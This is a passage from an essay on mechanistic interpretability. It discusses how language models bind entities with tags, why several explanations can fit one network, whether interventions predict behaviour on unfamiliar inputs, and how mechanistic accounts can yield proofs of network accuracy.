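To trace how it did this, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different starting number, such as 5 instead of 2. They then copied the network's activity at one token and layer from the second run into the first. If the network then output 5, that place was carrying the value. In the middle layers, the value moved along the chain from one assignment to the next. They also found a small set of directions in the activity that distinguished numbers and another that distinguished variable names. Swapping only these directions between programs had the expected effect 92% of the time for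 numbers and 87% for names. The network can therefore change a value without changing the name, which a table of whole programs could not do.

One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of the chain, so the network reuses some of its machinery across steps, as well as across different names and numbers. Wu and colleagues describe the solution as able to trace chains "to any depth", but they tested only the depths used in training. The value also moves to later layers as the chain gets longer. The network has twelve layers and would eventually run out if it followed a longer chain one step at a time, so this is not yet a loop like the one in column addition.

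The finished network kept its early shortcuts and overrides them when necessary, whereas the modular addition network lost its memorised answers once it had a general method. When the answer is on the first line, this network often still sends that number straight to the output. Perfect answers can therefore come from a mixture of a rule and a guess that happens to be right.

### Tags in language models

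Language models also have to keep track of arrangements that occur in a text for the first time. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used pairs of sentences. For example, one might state that Alice's home is the capital of France, and the other that Bob's is the capital of Thailand. A model that receives these sentences must connect Bob with Bangkok and not with Paris. They proposed that it gives each pair a tag, a list of numbers that it adds to the activity for the name and the activity for the country:

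activity for Alice = Alice + name tag 1

activity for France = France + country tag 1

Bob and Thailand get the second pair of tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many examples. They used it to swap the tags on the two countries without changing the countries themselves. Before the swap, an older language model with about 30 billion parameters was right at least 99% of the time. Afterwards, it gave the original answer at most 3% of the time, because it now connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored the original answers at least 97% of the time. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

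The tags also worked outside the task they came from. With three pairs, the model was right 88% of the time when it used tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. This is direct evidence that the model reuses one system of tags in different contexts, although Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where it used another method.

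Adding a tag is simpler than forming a tensor product, but it works only because the model keeps separate activations for each token. If the model summed the activations across tokens, Alice with tag 1 and Bob with tag 2 would give the same total as Alice with tag 2 and Bob with tag 1.

Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs at a time. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went up to twenty and found that models use more than one way to look up an answer. In one example, the prompt listed four people with what they love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and ended with a question about Tim. The researchers copied into it activity from a second prompt, in which Ann came second and loved pie and the question was about Ann. Three answers were then possible:

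- "Jam" if the copied activity pointed to the second pair in the list.
- "Ale" if it pointed to whatever goes with Ann.
- "Pie" if it pointed directly to the word "pie".

All three kinds of pointer occurred. The order of the pairs determined the answer near the beginning and end of a list of twenty, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the signal spread to neighbouring pairs. The other two kinds made up for this. For one small model, a formula combining all three matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, while a formula based on order alone scored 0.44.

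Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and they checked all ten of their tasks in two of those models. The mechanisms are therefore quite general, but they don't work equally well at every length. When the researchers inserted 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text, information about order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

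In these tasks the pairs stay the same throughout the text. When objects or people in a story move, a model has to change its bindings. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a circuit that does this when two lettered boxes swap their contents, but only for a single swap.

### Symbols or something like them

McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn to use Smolensky's tensor products without being designed to. For a network that reverses lists of letters, they fitted a tensor-product formula to the activity that represents each list. They then replaced that activity with the formula's output in the part of the network that writes the answer, and the network's behaviour hardly changed. They report similar results for seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

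They also edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which it was. It would have failed there if the model used an unrelated pattern for every pairing of a word and a role. But the formula replaces the whole process by which a network builds its representation, so its success is better evidence of what the representation contains than of how the network produces it.

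Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that such a network implements a symbolic system. For that to be true, we would have to be able to predict its answers from the symbols alone, as we can with a pocket calculator. The voltages in a calculator vary continuously, but its designers made sure that small variations don't change its answers. Some language models have a similar property. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a region of activity divided into cells, each of which stands for one person or thing and one relation. When the researchers moved a model's activity across the region, its answer switched at the boundary between two cells.

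The tags that Feng and Steinhardt studied are less like symbols. Mixtures of two tags also work as tags, and when two tags are close together, the model confuses the pairs and its accuracy falls to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Two symbols are either the same or different, so a purely symbolic account doesn't allow for tags that are too similar. The two findings come from different models and experiments, but they are compatible. A mechanism of this kind would behave like a symbolic system when its tags were far apart and would only approximate one as they got closer together.

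Whether the mechanism is of a third kind depends on how the model uses the parts. If it always retrieves a name before doing anything with it, as the models in the tag experiments seem to, it works much like a symbolic system with imperfect storage. If it sometimes transforms a whole structure at once, as with the sign change that swaps Ann and Bill, the symbolic description would give the right result but misdescribe the steps. Either process could use representations that fit McCoy and colleagues' formula.

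I think the network's details still matter despite the dilemma, even if its first side is now much weaker. Shared tags explain why a model that can identify who loves pie can also identify who loves jam, and training explains why the model has those tags. The symbolic description explains the link between the two abilities in the same way. But we also need to know how the network stores the tags to predict that it will track order less precisely in the middle of a list of twenty.

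## Whether looking inside settles what behaviour leaves open

Quine's two grammars allow the same sentences, but evidence from inside a speaker might favour one of them. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, record all its activity and change any part of it. They still have to work out which procedure the network carries out, and more than one description may fit everything they measure.

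### What an intervention adds to a probe

Suppose a probe can always detect from a model's activity at the end of "The keys to the cabinet" that the subject is plural. The activity contains this information, but so do the five words, and a powerful enough probe could learn to find the subject by itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, or check how much a probe could have memorised. Researchers never settled how simple a probe should be, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

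Even a simple probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity, which made the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Changing that information from plural to singular is a more specific test, because if the model then writes "is" instead of "are", the change has done more than damage the model.

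The swap doesn't show how the model worked out the number. It might have identified the subject or just taken the first noun. Both procedures produce "plural" here, and under both the swap would change the verb. To distinguish them, we would need another sentence, such as one that begins "Behind the cabinet, the keys", where the first noun is singular and the subject is plural. An intervention can therefore establish one step of a procedure without establishing the steps before it.

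### Thousands of readings of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines a network small enough to check every possible explanation. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two layers of three units between the inputs and the output. There are several ways to build this function from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right.

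The researchers searched for explanations from two directions:

- Starting with circuits, they tried every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then labelled the units in each circuit as logical steps, in every way that was consistent with the units' activity. There were about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.
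- Starting with algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's internal steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 such matches in all.

One reason there are so many labellings is that a unit's activity varies continuously, while a logical step is either true or false. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1 and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes "at least one input is 1" if we count activity above 0.3 as true, and "both inputs are 1" if we raise the threshold to 0.7. Later units may rule out one of these labels, but often they do not.

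Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

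Some of this variety may come from the network itself rather than from a failure to explain it. A network can contain several circuits that can each do the task, and a circuit that works on its own may contribute little when the rest of the network is present. The task also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few cases where the predictions of rival explanations could differ. By contrast, the formula for the modular addition network had to fit 12,769 sums.

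Still, the result supports Quine's suspicion more strongly than his own example did. Quine's linguists knew only what speakers say and accept, whereas Méloux and colleagues could measure everything in the network. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or accepting several explanations if they all help predict and control the network. Another possible response is to doubt that a description in terms of true and false is detailed enough, since both labels for the unit with three levels of activity discard a difference that later units might use.

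### When any mapping is allowed

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then answers with the other person. If we copy in the variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi". A network that follows the algorithm should also change its answer when we make the corresponding change to its activity.

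The researchers used a neural network as a flexible mapping and got the predicted answer every time from language models with random weights, which could not do the task. They also proved that every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible answer, and the network has enough units for the algorithm's variables.

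The explanation is similar to the one for powerful probes. If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, the mapping can in effect recover the whole sentence from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and then produce a pattern of activity that makes the network give that answer. The match would then be evidence about the mapping and almost none about the network. Taking it as evidence about the network would be the same mistake as attaching a new common cause to Davies's hundred compartments.

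This is close to Quine's problem. Someone could keep an unlikely bracketing of "nine minus four minus two" by changing another part of the theory, and here they could change the mapping. The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which compute each variable from weighted sums of the units' activity. The theorem does not hold under this restriction, but the restriction needs a justification.

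One justification for looking for information in weighted sums of activity is that every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information in this form. But units then transform the sum, so a network can also use information that no weighted sum reveals. Networks that place numbers on a circle are hard to classify, because each of a point's two coordinates may be a weighted sum of activity, but no weighted sum of the coordinates equals the number.

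The experiments provide some support for linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues tracked a 410-million-parameter model through training. The most flexible mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The success of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Intuitively, a good measure should behave this way, but the researchers admit that they cannot support this with a formal argument. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

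It may be more useful to require that a mapping also work on new inputs. When the researchers trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did badly. It had apparently learned something closer to a table for the names in its training set. This requirement would exclude many of these artificial matches without assuming that all information is linear. It would not guarantee a single answer, and the new test inputs would still be finite in number.

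### Predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs

If we understand a network's rule, we should be able to predict how it will treat inputs unlike any we have seen it process. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with strings of up to 40 brackets. A network could sort the training strings by either of two rules:

- Equal counts: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
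- Nesting: accept a string if the counts are equal and the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way.

Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, like "(())", or did neither, like "(()". The researchers trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the amount of weight decay and the random starting point. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

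Sixty-six networks accepted all of these strings, as the equal-counts rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Eighteen single-layer networks accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They could not have used that shortcut on the familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that break both rules. A shortcut can therefore determine a network's answers to unfamiliar inputs without visibly affecting its answers to familiar ones.

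Li and colleagues tried to predict each network's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. In some networks, an attention head at the end of the string distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, which is necessary for applying the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

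The researchers also measured how often a method would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above one that did not use nesting. Guessing would succeed half the time. Looking for the attention head succeeded 85% of the time, but knowing the number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay succeeded 95% of the time. When the researchers held out a whole combination of layers and weight decay, looking for the attention head did better than the training settings, succeeding 73% of the time. The settings alone succeeded 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

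The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. To remove the heads' attention patterns, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks whose heads always favoured the offending positions became worse at applying the nesting rule. In the more common type of head, the preference depended on whether the whole string ended with too many closing brackets. Networks with this type became better at applying the rule, so these heads had interfered with it even though they were a sign of it.

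Interventions on familiar inputs would have predicted these effects poorly. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated. The networks may have had spare mechanisms that worked on familiar strings but failed on unfamiliar ones. An intervention therefore shows what a component does on the inputs tested, and we need a further reason to expect it to do the same on other inputs.

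Li and colleagues similarly found that what predicts a network's behaviour may not cause it. They studied 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, while another rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". An attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which networks would use the correct rule, but removing its attention pattern made almost no difference. Such heads help forecast a network's answers, but they don't meet Evans's standard for tacit knowledge, which requires the state to help cause the judgements.

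### Proofs about every input

When the possible inputs are finite, researchers can sometimes turn an account of a network's mechanism into a proof that covers all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

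Running a network on every input would prove how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of its mechanism. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. For the input 5, 20, 63, 11, the researchers proved that if the network is right on all the relevant inputs made from 63, 11 and 5, and on all those made from 63, 11 and 20, it must also be right on this one. So they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

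| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on judging explanations of networks, treats such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, since a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. Running the model on every input, by contrast, amounts to checking a lookup table.

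Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combined the earlier teams' observations, and tested it as follows:

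1. They constructed an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculated how far the ideal network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. Because of the symmetry of the task, one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements.
3. They calculated the largest possible difference between the ideal network's scores and the real network's.
4. Wherever the margin in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3, the real network must give the right answer.

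A proof based on the explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair of inputs. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, although those were also accurate. Many of them worked differently from the explanation. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

The evidence for that earlier explanation came from interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work the way the explanation described, the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have counted against the explanation but were poor evidence for it. A failed proof, by contrast, is poor evidence against an explanation, because it may only mean that someone made an unnecessarily pessimistic assumption. A successful proof shows that an explanation is accurate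 enough to account for nearly all of a network's answers, though another explanation might do equally well.

Proofs can also reveal steps that an explanation has skipped. In a pizza network, the midpoint of two numbers gives half the angle of their sum, and the next layer has to double it. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the network on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the layer does it. Each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates the area under that curve, which calculus gives exactly. They could then put an upper limit on the layer's error for all 3,481 sums without running the network on them.

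### Inputs of any length

A proof that covers inputs of every length cannot involve checking them one at a time, so it needs a step that stays the same as the input grows. For a network that adds by columns, this would mean showing that each step depends only on two digits and a carry, and then checking all 200 combinations. It would also mean showing that the network applies this step to every column in turn, stops in the right place and does not accumulate rounding errors. Then, if the carry is right after one column, it is also right after the next, however long the input.

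*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports such a result for small components that researchers trained beside language models, using only yes-or-no answers. Each component's decisions depend on a finite table that can be read from its weights, and two finite calculations on that table determine whether the component is right for inputs of every size. The researchers had earlier proved that a language model's arithmetic was exact at every length by checking the finite number of limited views on which its steps depend. They also cite a computer-checked proof for a network that adds numbers of any length. That network was given the correct carry after every step during training, and there was no such proof for a version that learned only from the final carry.

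Testing could not establish these results, but they depend on each step of the network using a limited amount of information. In an ordinary transformer, a step can attend to every token, so there may be no finite table to check. The proofs also assume that the computer runs the weights correctly, and they do not answer Kripke's question about error.

### Why large models are much harder

A large model does many things at once, and any explanation of it leaves many small discrepancies. Gross and colleagues found that these are a serious problem even in a one-layer network. If 10,000 independent errors of similar size add up at random, the total is typically about 100 times as large as one of them. A proof without information about how they combine must allow for all of them having the same sign, which makes the total 10,000 times as large. The guarantee can then become worthless even though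 the network works well. The researchers suggest that we may have to settle for arguments about typical errors.

Explanations of large models also tend to describe a substitute for the model. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, for example, relied on an approximate copy made of features with recognisable meanings. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable such features are in five families of small language models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, scoring the overlap from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all the same). The average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 after replacing one word with a synonym, and from 0.13 to 0.54 after another model rephrased the whole sentence. In one example, features about workplace culture replaced features about growing a pathogen.

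The substitutes are not the only cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a substitute could differ from the original, and further training made these limits about 90% tighter in one layer of GPT-2. But the methods cannot yet handle a whole model, so each proof covers only one layer and small variations on a given sentence.

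A proof also needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. Addition has one, but most tasks people give language models do not. For ordinary conversation, researchers might prove a narrower property, such as that a model never reveals a particular password, without being able to prove that its replies are sensible.
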